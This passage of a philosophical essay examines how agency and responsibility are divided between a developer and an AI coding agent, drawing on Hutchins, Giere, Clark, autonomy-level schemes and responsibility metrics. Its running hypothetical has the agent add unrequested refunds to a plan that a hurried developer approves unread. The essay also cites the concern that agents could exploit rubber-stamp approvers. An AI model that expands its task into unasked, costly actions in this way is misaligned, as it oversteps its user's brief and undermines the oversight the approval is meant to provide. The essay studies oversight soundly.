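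| The agent's plan | Label each order, and refund equal charges made within an hour | The difference between a repeated charge and a second purchase |
| The changed code | The same rules in a form that runs | The reasons for the rules |
| The test output | One simulated slow reply leads to one charge | Whether the refunds are correct |
| The approval | Yes | Whether the developer read the plan |

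The mistake appears in the plan, and the code then copies it. Similarly, if a pilot opened the booklet to the wrong card, both dials would be set to the wrong speeds, and comparing them with each other or with the card wouldn't reveal the error. Only the weight display would, because its weight reading doesn't come from the card.

In the payment job, the shop's list of orders could serve the same purpose. A customer who placed two orders should pay twice, so anyone comparing the proposed refunds with that list would find the problem. If the agent instead tested whether its code refunds charges of the same amount made within an hour, the test would pass despite the error. Tracing information in this way can show which comparisons would reveal which errors, without a theory of what goes on inside the model or the developer.

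It also shows that an approval can be little evidence that someone looked at what they approved. In the fullest version of the cockpit check, the pilots say the actual speeds aloud, which is hard to do without looking at them, but the developer can approve the plan with the same keystroke whether or not they have looked at it.

The boundary is harder to draw. In the typical session that Anthropic described, the model interacts with the files and the command line roughly ten times as often as with its user. By the density rule, the system is usually the model, the files and the command line, with the developer outside it. If the developer stops to question the plan, looks up a few orders and crosses out the refunds, the developer and the plan briefly form a dense system of their own. A hurried developer who skips these checks stays outside. This fits Hutchins's idea that the boundary moves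 with the task.

But the density rule also excludes the hurried developer at the moment of approval, when one keystroke decides whether the shop gives its money away. The functional rule includes both developers, because in Plan mode the agent can't change the code until one of them approves, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Density is a measure of how much passes between two parts, and function is a test of whether the work needs both, but neither measures each side's share of the judgment.

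### Four claims in one theory

People who call the team a thinking system may mean several things, and Blomberg separates four claims within Hutchins's theory:

| Claim | What it holds | What it would mean for the payment job |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Observing people at work gives a better account of what minds do than laboratory studies have given | Researchers should study real coding sessions |
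| Computation | A team and its equipment compute by creating, changing and passing on representations, and cognitive science should study them as a unit | Researchers can follow the refund rule from the plan into the code |
| Extended processes | A person's thinking can include parts of the world outside the skull | The plan may be part of the developer's thinking while the developer works on it |
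| Agency | The team as a whole can be an agent, with its own memory, perception and reasoning | The developer and the coding agent, as one agent, decided to give refunds |

Only the agency claim implies that the team is an agent. The method claim is about where researchers should look. The computation claim describes how information moves, and information also moves through things nobody would call agents, such as an office's shared spreadsheet. The claim about extended processes starts with an agent, usually one person, and adds parts to it. Andy Clark, a leading defender of extended thinking, understands it this way and keeps the human organism at the center. On a ship's bridge, by contrast, often no single person controls the whole process.

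Hutchins seems to make the agency claim. According to Blomberg, he credits the navigation team with perceiving, remembering, detecting errors and reflecting on itself. He even credits it with confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. Others read him more cautiously. Mark Perry, who has used the theory to study workplaces, treats it as a way to represent a system for analysis, in which the analyst decides where the system's boundaries lie.

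Blomberg argues that the theory depends on the agency claim more than its supporters may realize. Even if a navigation team does compute a position, supporters must still explain why that should interest scientists who study minds, rather than those who study organizations. The density rule can't explain this because it tends to split the team up. But if the team were an agent, its computations would plausibly be its thinking, and cognitive scientists would have to study them.

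He also points out that this problem concerns the theory as an account of human cognition. Someone who wants to understand a particular workplace and what technology could do there can trace how information moves through it without deciding whether it has a mind. Tracing the information is enough to find the faulty step in the payment job, but it doesn't establish that the team decided to give refunds.

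The test that Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents doesn't settle the question either. A flight crew would surely pass, because it would fly faster if it learned that its plane stalled at higher speeds than the cards implied. But either pilot alone would pass too, and a team that contains agents will often pass only because its members do. To show that the team is itself an agent, someone would have to find it adapting toward a goal that none of its members was pursuing.

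### Whether a team can think

In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) accept that people can do things with tools that they can't do without them. Someone multiplying 347 by 957 on paper, for example, doesn't have to remember which digit to carry. But on their view, the paper only lets the brain do easier work, and all the thinking still takes place in the brain. They compare this to cutting branches with long-handled shears. We can treat the gardener and the shears as one system for cutting, but that gives us no reason to believe the processes in the gardener's muscles continue into the blades.

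Adams and Aizawa have no objection in principle to thinking outside the skull. Some spiders digest their prey outside their bodies, and thinking could have turned out to be like that. Adams and Aizawa even accept a principle that Clark and David Chalmers use to argue for extended thinking, that a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts outside it. But they believe that none of the processes in our tools would in fact qualify.

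One of Adams and Aizawa's reasons is that thinking must involve some content whose meaning doesn't come from people's agreement about how to use it. The figure 227 on a speed card stands for a speed because people agreed to use numerals that way, whereas a thought that the cat is on the mat needs no such agreement to mean what it does. Adams and Aizawa admit that philosophers disagree about where the meaning of such thoughts comes from.

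Adams and Aizawa also object to calling a process cognitive because it produces the same behavior as a cognitive one. A gigantic table of stored answers might give all the right replies without thinking. This objection is awkward for Hutchins, whose best point about the cockpit was that the markers work differently from a pilot's memory. Adams and Aizawa can agree and ask why anyone should call both remembering. Hutchins's answer is that a complete theory of individual memory still wouldn't explain how the crew gets its speeds right, because so much of the work happens outside anyone's head. That is a good reason to study the cockpit, but a weaker reason to call both processes remembering.

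According to Blomberg, the philosopher Robert Rupert goes further. Rupert accepts that a ship's crew and its equipment compute, in a sense, but he sees nothing to gain from calling them a cognitive system. A group mind would have to use mental representations, but the marks on a chart are only conventional symbols that sometimes prompt thoughts in the people who read them. Critics of group minds also argue that the members' behavior and communication explain everything the group does. The plotter is the one who knows the ship's position, even if the team was needed to find it.

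Blomberg offers a tentative reply based on how psychologists explain individual people. They explain some of what a person does by the person's beliefs, and some by brain processing the person is unaware of. A team might also have two levels. A bearing in the log is a symbol that sailors read, but it also has a role in the whole team's computation. If some representations had a role in that computation without being any member's thought, we probably couldn't explain the team's behavior just by adding up what its members think. That would be a reason to treat the team as a kind of agent.

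This is the best reply available, because it specifies what supporters of team agency would have to find. The refund rule looks like a candidate, since it controlled what the shop did with its money and the hurried developer never thought about it. But the more of a mind we attribute to the coding agent that wrote the rule, the less the example supports a team mind. If the agent has thoughts, the rule was one member's thought, and Rupert's kind of explanation works well. If it has none, the rule guided the team without being anyone's thought, and Blomberg's reply has some force.

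A language model also complicates the objection about meaning. People agreed on what the numerals on a speed card stand for, but no such agreement fixed what a model's internal states stand for. Some of the theories of content that Adams and Aizawa mention, such as Fred Dretske's, hold that a state can represent something because its function is to indicate that thing. A trained model might conceivably have states like that. If it did, the model would be a second thinker on the team, but that would not make the team as a whole a thinker.

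Toon identifies a different limit, which would remain even if everyone agreed that teams think. Hutchins used the vision scientist David Marr's scheme for describing a computation at three levels: what the system computes, how it represents the problem and what physically carries out the steps. According to Toon, distributed cognition is a claim about the third level. It doesn't explain why a team is solving one problem rather than another, or why it represents the problem as it does. Traditional Micronesian navigators, for example, think of the canoe as still while the water moves past it. Like Western navigators, they combine separate constraints to get a single position, but we can't learn why the two traditions represent the sea so differently by observing a crew at work. Hutchins himself turned to the history of charts and instruments to explain Western practice.

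This gap is inconvenient for coding agents because it concerns planning decisions. We can trace how "refund equal charges made within an hour" got from the plan into the code. The trace will often also show where a planning decision first appears, such as the decision to make refunds part of the job or to count a single simulated slow reply as proof of success. But the theory doesn't explain why anyone made that decision, or whether somebody else should have made it.

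### Making the pair the thing to align

*Channels and Substrates* (2026) takes the team as the starting point for designing AI. It uses Hutchins to argue against the common practice of inserting AI into people's work as an independent agent. It proposes instead building computation into the instruments and displays around people, so that intelligence emerges from how they interact. A speed card is a good model because it does part of the crew's thinking without directing anyone. But putting AI in the background doesn't guarantee that it has no goals, since a recommender that learns to influence its users is also part of their surroundings.

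In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins proposed looking past individual cases of people thinking with objects to the whole cultural setting in which they think. In May 2024, he presented a project called *Distributed cognition and cognitive ethnography meet generative artificial intelligence* at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study. He planned to study what happens inside a person together with what happens around them, and to model the inside on the architecture of generative AI. This would fill a gap in his 1995 book, which had avoided any commitment about how computation works inside individuals. The AI would serve as a model of a crew member's mind rather than as another member of the crew. The announcement gives no results.

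*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply this view to alignment. It argues that treating AI as an external system and constraining it cannot make it safe, and that the person and the AI should be aligned as one system. This would happen through "cognitive co-regulation", in which each limits and corrects the other. People would still set goals and make value judgments, while AI would contribute abilities such as recognizing patterns and quickly combining information.

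Their main argument is that an AI system can affect what a person notices, and which options seem worth considering, before the person starts to deliberate. They call this early stage "System 0", a name borrowed from researchers who added it to the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Oversight that starts when someone reads the AI's output would therefore start too late. For instance, if the coding agent's plan listed the refunds as routine cleanup, even an attentive developer might never ask whether customers were owed the money.

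Gutoreva and colleagues also worry about people who leave the evaluating to AI. Research on automation has found that people who rely too heavily on automated recommendations become worse at spotting errors. Earlier work on this problem, they say, assumed that designers could keep a human supervisor in control by choosing the right level of automation and helping people trust it the right amount. Gutoreva and colleagues think AI agents undermine that assumption, because systems that work through long tasks change the strategies a supervisor would use to check them.

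They consider the objection that real coordination needs two parties who share goals and adapt to each other at a similar pace, and that people and AI systems don't. They reply that people often coordinate well while contributing very different things. This is true but answers only part of the objection. Two people who contribute different things can still understand what they are trying to achieve together, and the dispute is about whether a person and an AI system can do that.

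The paper provides much less evidence than its conclusion needs. It is a position paper, and its authors acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework. They suggest a few possible measures for its main ideas, but regard measuring them as an open problem. System 0 itself has no direct empirical support yet. They developed many of their claims with conversational systems in mind, and they warn that these may not apply to agents working over long periods. The studies they cite support parts of the argument, such as the danger of relying too much on automation. But the paper doesn't compare co-regulation with outside constraint, which would be necessary to show that co-regulation works better.

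The claim that outside constraints can't provide safety is also too strong. If the coding agent had had no access to the account that pays refunds, the shop would have kept its money however inattentive the developer was. Such a limit can prevent the loss even though it won't make the developer a better judge of plans.

The joint system also can't be the only unit of analysis. An investigator has to separate a program from its user to find out whether the program misleads the user, and anyone fixing a failure has to separate them too. The shop could retrain the model, block refunds, or show the developer a list of affected customers before asking for approval, and each of these changes a different part of the team.

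## The view that agency stays with people however widely thinking is shared

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepted nearly everything Hutchins reported about ships and cockpits, but he didn't believe that a team is an agent. He thought that people and machines together could do thinking that the people couldn't do alone, but that only the people could know or intend anything, or be responsible for what happened. On this view, the developer would be the only agent in the payment job, however much of the work the machine did.

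### The Hubble telescope and its staff

Giere's main example was the Hubble Space Telescope. Its detectors record light from a distant galaxy, computers in orbit and on the ground process the signal, and satellites relay it. Each step alters the signal slightly before an astronomer sees the image. Nobody could produce these images without the equipment, so Giere counted the telescope and its staff as one distributed cognitive system. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (Giere, 2003), he called the system a hybrid of a physical instrument, computers, and scientists who interpret images as members of a human culture. But in *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Giere, 2006), he argued that the people were its only source of agency.

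Giere had come slowly to the idea of a wider system. In the mid-1980s he spent time at a cyclotron in Indiana, a machine that fires light ions at heavy nuclei. He took care to photograph its instruments with no people or other equipment in the picture, which he calls a mistake in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*. He also came to think that "Who is gathering the data?" was a poor question, because the accelerator, the detectors, the computers and the staff gather it together.

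Giere stopped short of positing a group agent because he thought it explained nothing extra. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina had studied physics experiments that took several years and several hundred people. No individual could have produced the results, so she treated the experiment itself as the knower and was tempted to credit it with a sort of consciousness. Giere thought she felt forced into this because she assumed that knowledge must always have a knower that produced it. Physicists can say "these experiments indicate that *p*" without naming a knower, and each of them can learn the result afterwards.

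He made the same point about one person using a desktop computer to multiply ten-digit numbers. The pair gets answers faster than the person could alone, but it would be odd to say that the pair regrets forgetting an answer.

Giere thought that if scientists ever settled whether minds can extend beyond people, they would do so through many decisions about how best to develop a science of cognition. He didn't present his own view as a discovery about minds. That makes it hard to refute, but it also means that new kinds of machine could give people a reason to drop it.

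He still needed a rule for where a cognitive system ends. The cyclotron runs on electricity from a power plant, which burns coal from the western United States, and he didn't want to include the mines. He proposed that a part belongs to the system if it influences which result comes out, but not if it only makes getting a result possible. The operator who keeps the beam steady belongs, as would a computer in Montana that processed the data, but a coal mine in Montana doesn't.

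This rule separates the two developers better than Hutchins's rules did. The careful developer changes what the shop does by crossing out the refunds. The hurried developer's keystroke lets the plan go ahead, much as electricity lets the cyclotron run, but doesn't affect what the plan contains. The hurried developer does influence the job by asking the agent to stop the double charges, and so belongs to the system that stops them. But this developer, the only agent Giere recognizes in the hurried case, contributes to the refunds only by letting them go ahead.

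### Vaesen's objection

Krist Vaesen thought that Giere couldn't spread the thinking out while keeping the knowledge in people. Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, starts from how engineers divide a system into parts. Each part does something different from the whole: no single part of a watch keeps time, but together they do. Suppose that the job of Hubble and its staff is to produce knowledge. Vaesen divides the work roughly into four steps, which we could group in two ways:

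```
one system:   [ capture → transmit → display → know ]
two systems:  [ capture → transmit → display ] → [ know ]
```

If only people can know things, then a scientist carries out the last step, producing knowledge. But producing knowledge is also the job of the whole system, and a part that does the whole job is a system of its own. Vaesen therefore prefers the view that a telescope supplies data and a scientist turns them into knowledge, which is the traditional picture Giere wanted to replace.

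Vaesen considered the reply that the scientist depends on the telescope, and answered that dependence isn't enough, because we also depend on the sun to see and nobody counts it as part of our minds. Giere could fairly respond with his rule about coal mines. Sunlight makes seeing possible, but the telescope's detectors affect what the astronomer believes about a particular galaxy. That is a reason to study the astronomer and the telescope together, even if only the astronomer can have beliefs.

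Giere (2011), in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, rejected a different part of the argument. Vaesen had taken distributed cognition to require parity between people and instruments, so that if a person can know things, an instrument or a whole system can too. Giere replied that Vaesen had misinterpreted the parity principle, which Giere rejected anyway. He held that scientific thinking has people at its center but isn't confined to their bodies.

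The same things pass from the telescope to the scientist in both men's diagrams, and either diagram would do for tracing an error. But Vaesen is right that the wider system doesn't help explain how somebody comes to know something. He imagined equipment that did all the calculations and wrote a brilliant report on the age of the universe. On Giere's assumptions, the equipment would produce no knowledge until a scientist approved the report, and to explain that knowledge we would have to look at the scientist's reasons for approving it.

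A coding agent's plan is a report of this kind. Giere expected astronomers to know that the system was reliable, but not to check every step behind an image. Similarly, a developer who has compared many of an agent's refund plans with the shop's orders, and found them sound, might have good reason to approve another without reading every line. The hurried developer has no such evidence, so wouldn't have known that the refunds were owed even if they had been.

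### Clark's organism at the center

Andy Clark extends the mind further beyond the body than Giere does, but he also keeps a person at the center. Under the parity principle, which he proposed with David Chalmers, whatever would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it.

Clark and Chalmers illustrated the principle with Otto, who has a poor memory and writes down what he needs in a notebook. His notebook has the address of the Museum of Modern Art in New York, while Inga remembers it. Otto uses the notebook to get to 53rd Street much as Inga uses her memory, so they concluded that Otto believed the museum was there even before he looked it up. Clark later complained that both friends and critics had misread the principle as requiring the notebook to work like a brain. He only wanted to stop people from disqualifying a process because of where it happens.

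For Clark, an outside process counts as part of someone's thinking only if it serves a purpose such as remembering or finding out, and belongs to a particular agent. Close interaction isn't enough, since a sailor and a sailboat respond to each other all the time without forming one thinker. The refund rule in the unread plan probably fails the second condition, because the hurried developer neither wrote it nor knows it exists. Otto, by contrast, put the address in his notebook and can use it when he wants to.

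Hutchins objected to Clark's placing the brain at the center of the wider system. In Clark's account, people solve a problem with whatever mix of memory, paper and gadgets takes the least effort, and the brain does most of the work of assembling that mix. Clark denied that the brain contains an inner executive that directs everything else, but Hutchins thought he had made the brain itself the executive of the wider system. Hutchins attributed much of this work to cultural practices. When people queue at a counter, for example, their places in line show who arrived first, so nobody has to remember the whole order, and they are using a practice that none of them invented. Hutchins therefore left it to researchers to determine, using his density rule, whether a given system has one center, several or none.

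Clark replied that he and Hutchins were describing different timescales. Culture supplies pen and paper, a method for long multiplication and years of schooling. But when someone multiplies two numbers, a brain coordinates the glances, remembered products and written digits from moment to moment. Kiverstein and Newsome (2012), in *Socially distributed cognitive agency*, trace the disagreement to the relation between brains and culture. Clark treats culture as a cause of what brains do, while Hutchins treats it as part of what makes that activity the kind of thinking it is.

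Coding agents complicate Clark's reply, because he put the brain at the center mainly for its role in moment-to-moment coordination. In a coding session, the model does much of the coordinating, and for those few minutes the developer is one of the resources the model draws on. Clark allowed for something like this when he said that the brain was the essential core of a person's thinking "currently at least".

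Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, asks how systems like ChatGPT compare with human brains and minds. Whether such a system can become part of someone's thinking is a separate question. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose "midtended" cognition as a category between intended creation, which a person steers from within, and extended thinking, which draws on outside resources. The term describes hybrid processes in which an AI system repeatedly produces structured material as a person works.

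Suppose the developer starts typing "Label each order so that", and the model finishes the sentence and adds "and refund past duplicates". The developer glances at it and keeps it. Because the developer accepted the whole sentence but wrote only part of it, it is hard to say whether they intended the refunds. Otto's notebook doesn't raise this problem because Otto writes the entries himself.

### AI as a tool in human hands

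Margaryan (2025) takes the view further than Clark or Giere needed to. The historian Yuval Harari had claimed in a television interview that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan calls this an error. Margaryan also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, arguing that collaborators need a similar capacity to act intentionally and bear responsibility, and prefers to regard AI as an advanced tool under firm human control.

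The word "tool" is broader here than in tool AI. Karnofsky's tool reports a plan and stops, but a coding agent in Auto mode would also be a tool for Margaryan, because Margaryan's test is whether the system has agency and not whether it acts. Agency on this account requires forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, none of which machines currently have. The essay lists these requirements without explaining how anyone would test for them. On an ordinary reading of the terms, a coding agent does at least some of what they describe:

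| Requirement | What a coding agent does in the payment job |
|---|---|
| Forethought | It works out a plan before editing any code |
| Intentionality | It keeps working toward one charge per order through many separate steps |
| Self-reactiveness | It compares the test results with what it was trying to achieve, and changes its approach |
| Self-reflexivity | It can criticize its own plan when asked, though the criticism may not reflect how it arrived at the plan |

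Margaryan could reply that this only looks like agency, and that a machine has no purposes of its own. That may be true, but the essay gives no argument for it. Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts when the effects of its actions change gives some reason to doubt it.

Much of the essay is a recommendation. Margaryan argues that AI should remain under human control and that how we talk about AI affects how we design and regulate it. Both points could hold even if Harari were right about the machines. Margaryan also warns against becoming too dependent on AI, which suggests that calling it a tool does not guarantee that people are in charge.

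J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 proposal, discussed in the same essay, gives a more useful standard. Licklider, a computer scientist, imagined a partnership in which people would set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work. The tasks left to people are largely planning decisions, and a coding agent that writes its own test for double charging makes some of them. The developer can take those decisions back, but the software doesn't ensure that this happens.

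### A telescope doesn't decide to give refunds

Giere's view suits Hubble because astronomers choose what to look at and engineers chose how the equipment would process the light. If an image has a strange feature, the cause is usually somebody's choice, a fault or the physics of the instrument. But nobody chose the rule about refunding equal charges made within an hour. The developer never mentioned refunds, and the engineers who built the model had never heard of this shop.

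Giere could answer that many things, such as landslides, happen without an agent behind them. But unlike a landslide, the coding agent could respond to what it read. If it had found a note saying that customers often buy two of the same item, it would probably have dropped the rule or asked about it. To predict what the shop will do next, it helps to know what the agent is trying to achieve and what it has read. Leaving the machine out of the list of agents therefore has a drawback that leaving out a telescope didn't have.

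So the view fails for coding agents if agency means choosing and adapting. It may still hold if agency also requires knowing things and being answerable for them. Giere and Margaryan both treat these two kinds of agency as one, which mattered little when machines had neither kind.

### Who answers for the refunds

In *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, Hanson (2008) wanted to assign moral responsibility to whole combinations of people and things, on the grounds that moral responsibility is a kind of causal responsibility. In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, Giere replied that this doesn't follow, even for someone who judges morality by consequences. An object can be necessary for a result without being responsible for it. The cyclotron couldn't have run without coal, but nobody would hold the coal responsible for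 a bad measurement.

People can still be responsible for what machines do, even if machines make choices. A dog may decide to chase a cyclist, but we still expect its owner to pay for any damage it causes. A cashier is certainly an agent, yet if the cashier overcharges a customer, the shop owes the difference.

The simplest reason for holding people responsible, that nobody else did anything, no longer applies when a coding agent acts. Responsibility has to rest instead on what people can do and what they chose. A person can return the money, accept a penalty and work differently next time, and a person chose to give the agent access to the account that pays refunds.

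That person may not be the developer. If the developer was the only agent involved, the developer had to take all the blame. But if we ask who could have prevented the loss, the manager who allowed two minutes for each approval is also partly responsible, and perhaps so is the company that sold the AI agent. It also matters whether the refunds were in the first line of the plan or buried among forty routine changes.

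The shop could still simplify matters by stating in every contract that developers answer for whatever their agents do. That would give developers a reason to read the plans. But it wouldn't change what happened in the earlier job, where the hurried developer approved the refunds without knowing about them.

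## The view that agency comes in parts, and how to measure who supplies them

We could treat agency as a set of parts and ask which member of the team supplied each one. In the payment job, the developer wanted the double charging to stop, and the coding agent found the cause, chose a remedy and changed the code. Asking which of them was the agent assumes that one of them supplied everything an agent needs.

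### Four parts of an agent

The LessWrong user owencb (2024), in *Decomposing Agency*, listed four things we generally expect an agent to have. Someone making a cup of tea has a goal (the tea), situational awareness (they know where they are and where the kettle is), planning capacity (they work out that they should go downstairs and put the kettle on) and the capacity to act (hands and legs). People usually have all four, so it is easy to assume that an AI agent will too. But people also borrow these parts from each other, and *Decomposing Agency* describes several ways a person and an AI system could divide them:

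| Arrangement | The person supplies | The AI supplies | In the payment job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning adviser | Goals, awareness, capacity to act | Planning | The developer describes the fault to a chatbot, which suggests labeling each order, and the developer edits the code |
| Planning oracle | Goals, capacity to act | Awareness, planning | The AI reads the code and logs itself and recommends a plan, which the developer carries out |
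| Agentic tool | Goals, awareness of the wider situation | Awareness of local details, planning within the task, capacity to act | The developer has found the cause and tells the AI to label each order and leave past charges alone, and the AI works out how |
| Autonomous agent | Goals | Everything else | The developer asks the AI to stop the double charging, and it investigates, picks a remedy and applies it |

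Each arrangement has a human counterpart. A coach is a planning adviser, and a doctor who runs tests and then recommends treatment at home is a planning oracle. An employee who builds a website to a design brief works like an agentic tool. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma according to the patient's wishes is an autonomous agent.

Karnofsky's distinction depends only on who has the capacity to act. By his definition, the adviser and the oracle are tool AI, while the agentic tool, despite its name, is agent AI. Yet the developer who instructs an agentic tool has already decided about refunds before the AI starts, whereas a developer who carries out an oracle's plan without reading it has only set a goal and entered the commands. owencb points out that the actor in the oracle arrangement needn't be a full agent. A company, as a legal entity, has a goal and takes formal actions, but its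 board does the thinking. The developer who doesn't read the plan is in much the same position as the company.

The adviser and the oracle also go wrong in different ways. The adviser works only from what the developer describes, so if the developer forgets to mention that customers sometimes buy the same thing twice, the advice won't account for it. An oracle could find this in the shop's orders, but then the developer may not know what data it used.

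The proposal leaves open whether a planner would have goals of its own. People can work out how a burglar would break into their house without wanting to rob it, so planning without ulterior motives seems possible in principle. But owencb accepts that it may be hard to build a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals of its own.

Sometimes both sides supply the same part. The developer's goal was to stop the double charges, and the agent added the goal of returning money. *Decomposing Agency* lists such sharing as an open question. The machine's side also has parts. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) separates the language model, which produces text, from the surrounding software, which turns the text into actions. That software usually determines which actions are available, what earlier information the model can use, and when it retries or stops. The software's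 makers have therefore decided part of how every job will go before any developer types a request.

### Stages of automation and roles for users

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents that organizations build in-house, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. A single scale runs together things that can vary separately, such as how much a machine finds out and how much it decides. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into four stages, each of which a machine can do to any degree from not at all to completely:

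| Stage | In the payment job |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting the logs, the code and the orders |
| Analyzing it | Working out that the service resends a charge when the provider is slow |
| Choosing an action | Deciding to label orders, and whether to refund |
| Carrying it out | Editing the code and sending the refunds |

This is more informative than calling a system a "tool" or an "agent". A coding agent in Plan mode does nearly all of the first two stages, recommends something at the third, and waits at the fourth. But the model has no way to combine the stages into a single measure. If one system does all the analysis and none of the choosing, and another does the reverse, the model can't be used to determine which leaves more to the person. It also describes only how the designers allocated the work. In Plan mode, the choice of action is assigned to the developer, whether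 or not the developer actually makes one.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the user instead. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five roles the user can have. To illustrate them, they imagine giving one agent the same request each time, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy:

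| User's role | What the user does | In the research job |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Finds reports and asks for summaries |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | Edits the plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Asks the agent to put off the data analysis, and the agent redoes the plan |
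| Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential | Supplies a password, and confirms the report format the agent has picked |
| Observer | Watches, and can shut the agent down | Receives the finished report |

The model, the software it can use and the request are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. An agent that runs all day unattended but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and very little capability. The scheme has had some influence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses it to set how strictly an organization should govern an agent.

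A user supplies more of the judgment as a consultant than as an approver. The consultant's agent asks what the report should be like, whereas the approver's agent picks a format and asks for approval. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and rubber-stamp whatever they receive, and that an agent with bad aims could exploit this. They also note that if a user can trigger a risky action with one simple approval, the agent is about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

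A role describes only what the design allows a user to do, so two people in the same role can contribute very different amounts. Both developers in Plan mode, for example, had the same chance to change the plan.

To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". A tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester repeats the tasks while offering approvals, then advice, and then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches that rate. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level. This would be a useful measure of how much help an agent needs. But the same agent would need more help with harder tasks, so its level would fall even though its makers hadn't changed how it treats its user. That fits poorly with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate. The test also can't measure how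 much a user contributes when the agent needs no help, which is the hurried developer's situation whenever the plan is right.

### Doing the work and steering it

Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, separates who carries out a step from who steers the work. Steering, or "cognitive governance", means setting the goal and the standard of success, choosing the next step, deciding when to stop and making the final judgment. Ru credits the term to Zhu and colleagues, who used it to distinguish people who depend on AI from people who hand over work but keep directing it.

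Whoever writes the code may not be the one making the decisions. One developer might let the agent write every line but choose the remedy, the test and when to stop. Another might type all the code but take the diagnosis, the remedy and the definition of success from a chatbot. If we counted keystrokes, we would wrongly conclude that the second developer was in charge.

Governance largely overlaps with planning decisions, but Ru asks who has *effective* authority over those decisions, which is harder to see. In one of Ru's examples, a person reads and submits something an AI system wrote. The person may have judged it by their own standards or accepted the standards that came with it. The sequence of events is the same in both cases, so no one could tell from a log of the session which had happened.

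Ru also treats a person's understanding of the problem as a part of agency that AI can change separately. Suppose the agent reports 500 "duplicate charges" when it has actually found 500 pairs of equal charges made within an hour of each other. A developer who adopts that phrase will probably not ask whether some of the charges were second purchases. The developer still makes the final decision, but about a problem that the agent has described wrongly.

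Ru offers testable predictions but no data, and gives no procedure for scoring who governs. The account is most useful as a description of what a measure should detect.

### Counting decisions

The simplest measure is to list the decisions and count how many each party made. Suppose the payment job contains four planning decisions and six execution decisions. The developer makes three of the planning decisions (what counts as fixed, how to prevent repeat charges and whether to accept the result) and one execution decision (which tests to run). The agent makes the fourth planning decision, to refund past charges, and the other five execution decisions, such as which file to edit and where to store the label for each order.

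| Decisions | Developer | Agent | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Execution | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| All | 4 | 6 | 40% |

Unlike the overall figure of 40%, the separate rows show that the developer mostly steers and the agent mostly does the work.

But the agent's one planning decision was the expensive one. Suppose the wrongly paid refunds cost the shop $9,000, while a mistake in any of the other nine decisions would have cost $200 to fix. If we weight each decision by the cost of getting it wrong, the total is $10,800. The developer's four decisions account for $800 of that, so the developer's share is now 7%. Weighting improves the measure, but it requires knowing what each mistake would cost, and people often learn that only afterward.

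The count also depends on how finely the log divides the work. If the agent's five execution decisions took 35 commands, listing each command as a separate decision lowers the developer's overall share from 40% to 10% for the same work.

Acceptance causes a different problem, because the count gives a developer one decision out of ten whether or not they read the result before accepting it. A developer who reads all of it has reconsidered every earlier decision, including the refunds, while one who accepts it unread has reconsidered none. Giving acceptance more weight would raise both scores equally.

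### How much the machine's output leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's contribution by how well someone who knew everything about the machine's side could predict the final outcome across many cases, rather than by counting decisions. If the prediction would always be right, the person contributed nothing.

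Their measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain a result is. When a result has two possible values with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, its entropy is

```
H = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)
```

An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that always comes out the same way has an entropy of 0. Douer and Meyer define the human share of responsibility for an outcome *Z* as

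```
Resp(Z) = H(Z | machine) / H(Z)
```

The denominator is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The numerator is the average uncertainty that remains once we know what information the machine acquired, how it analyzed it and which action it selected. The ratio runs from 0, when these completely determine the outcome, to 1, when the outcome is independent of them. If the machine gives a recommendation *Y* with two possible values, the numerator becomes H(*Z* | *Y*). *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this simpler form to examine how well the model describes how people behave when working with such systems.

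Suppose the agent goes through pairs of equal charges and recommends "refund" for half of them and "keep" for the other half. A developer who always follows the recommendation scores 0, because the recommendation, *Y*, determines the outcome, *Z*. If the developer instead reverses one recommendation in ten at random, refunds still happen half the time, so H(*Z*) is 1. The outcome matches the recommendation with probability 0.9, so the entropy of *Z* given *Y* is about 0.47. The developer therefore scores about 0.47, even though the random reversals are right only by chance.

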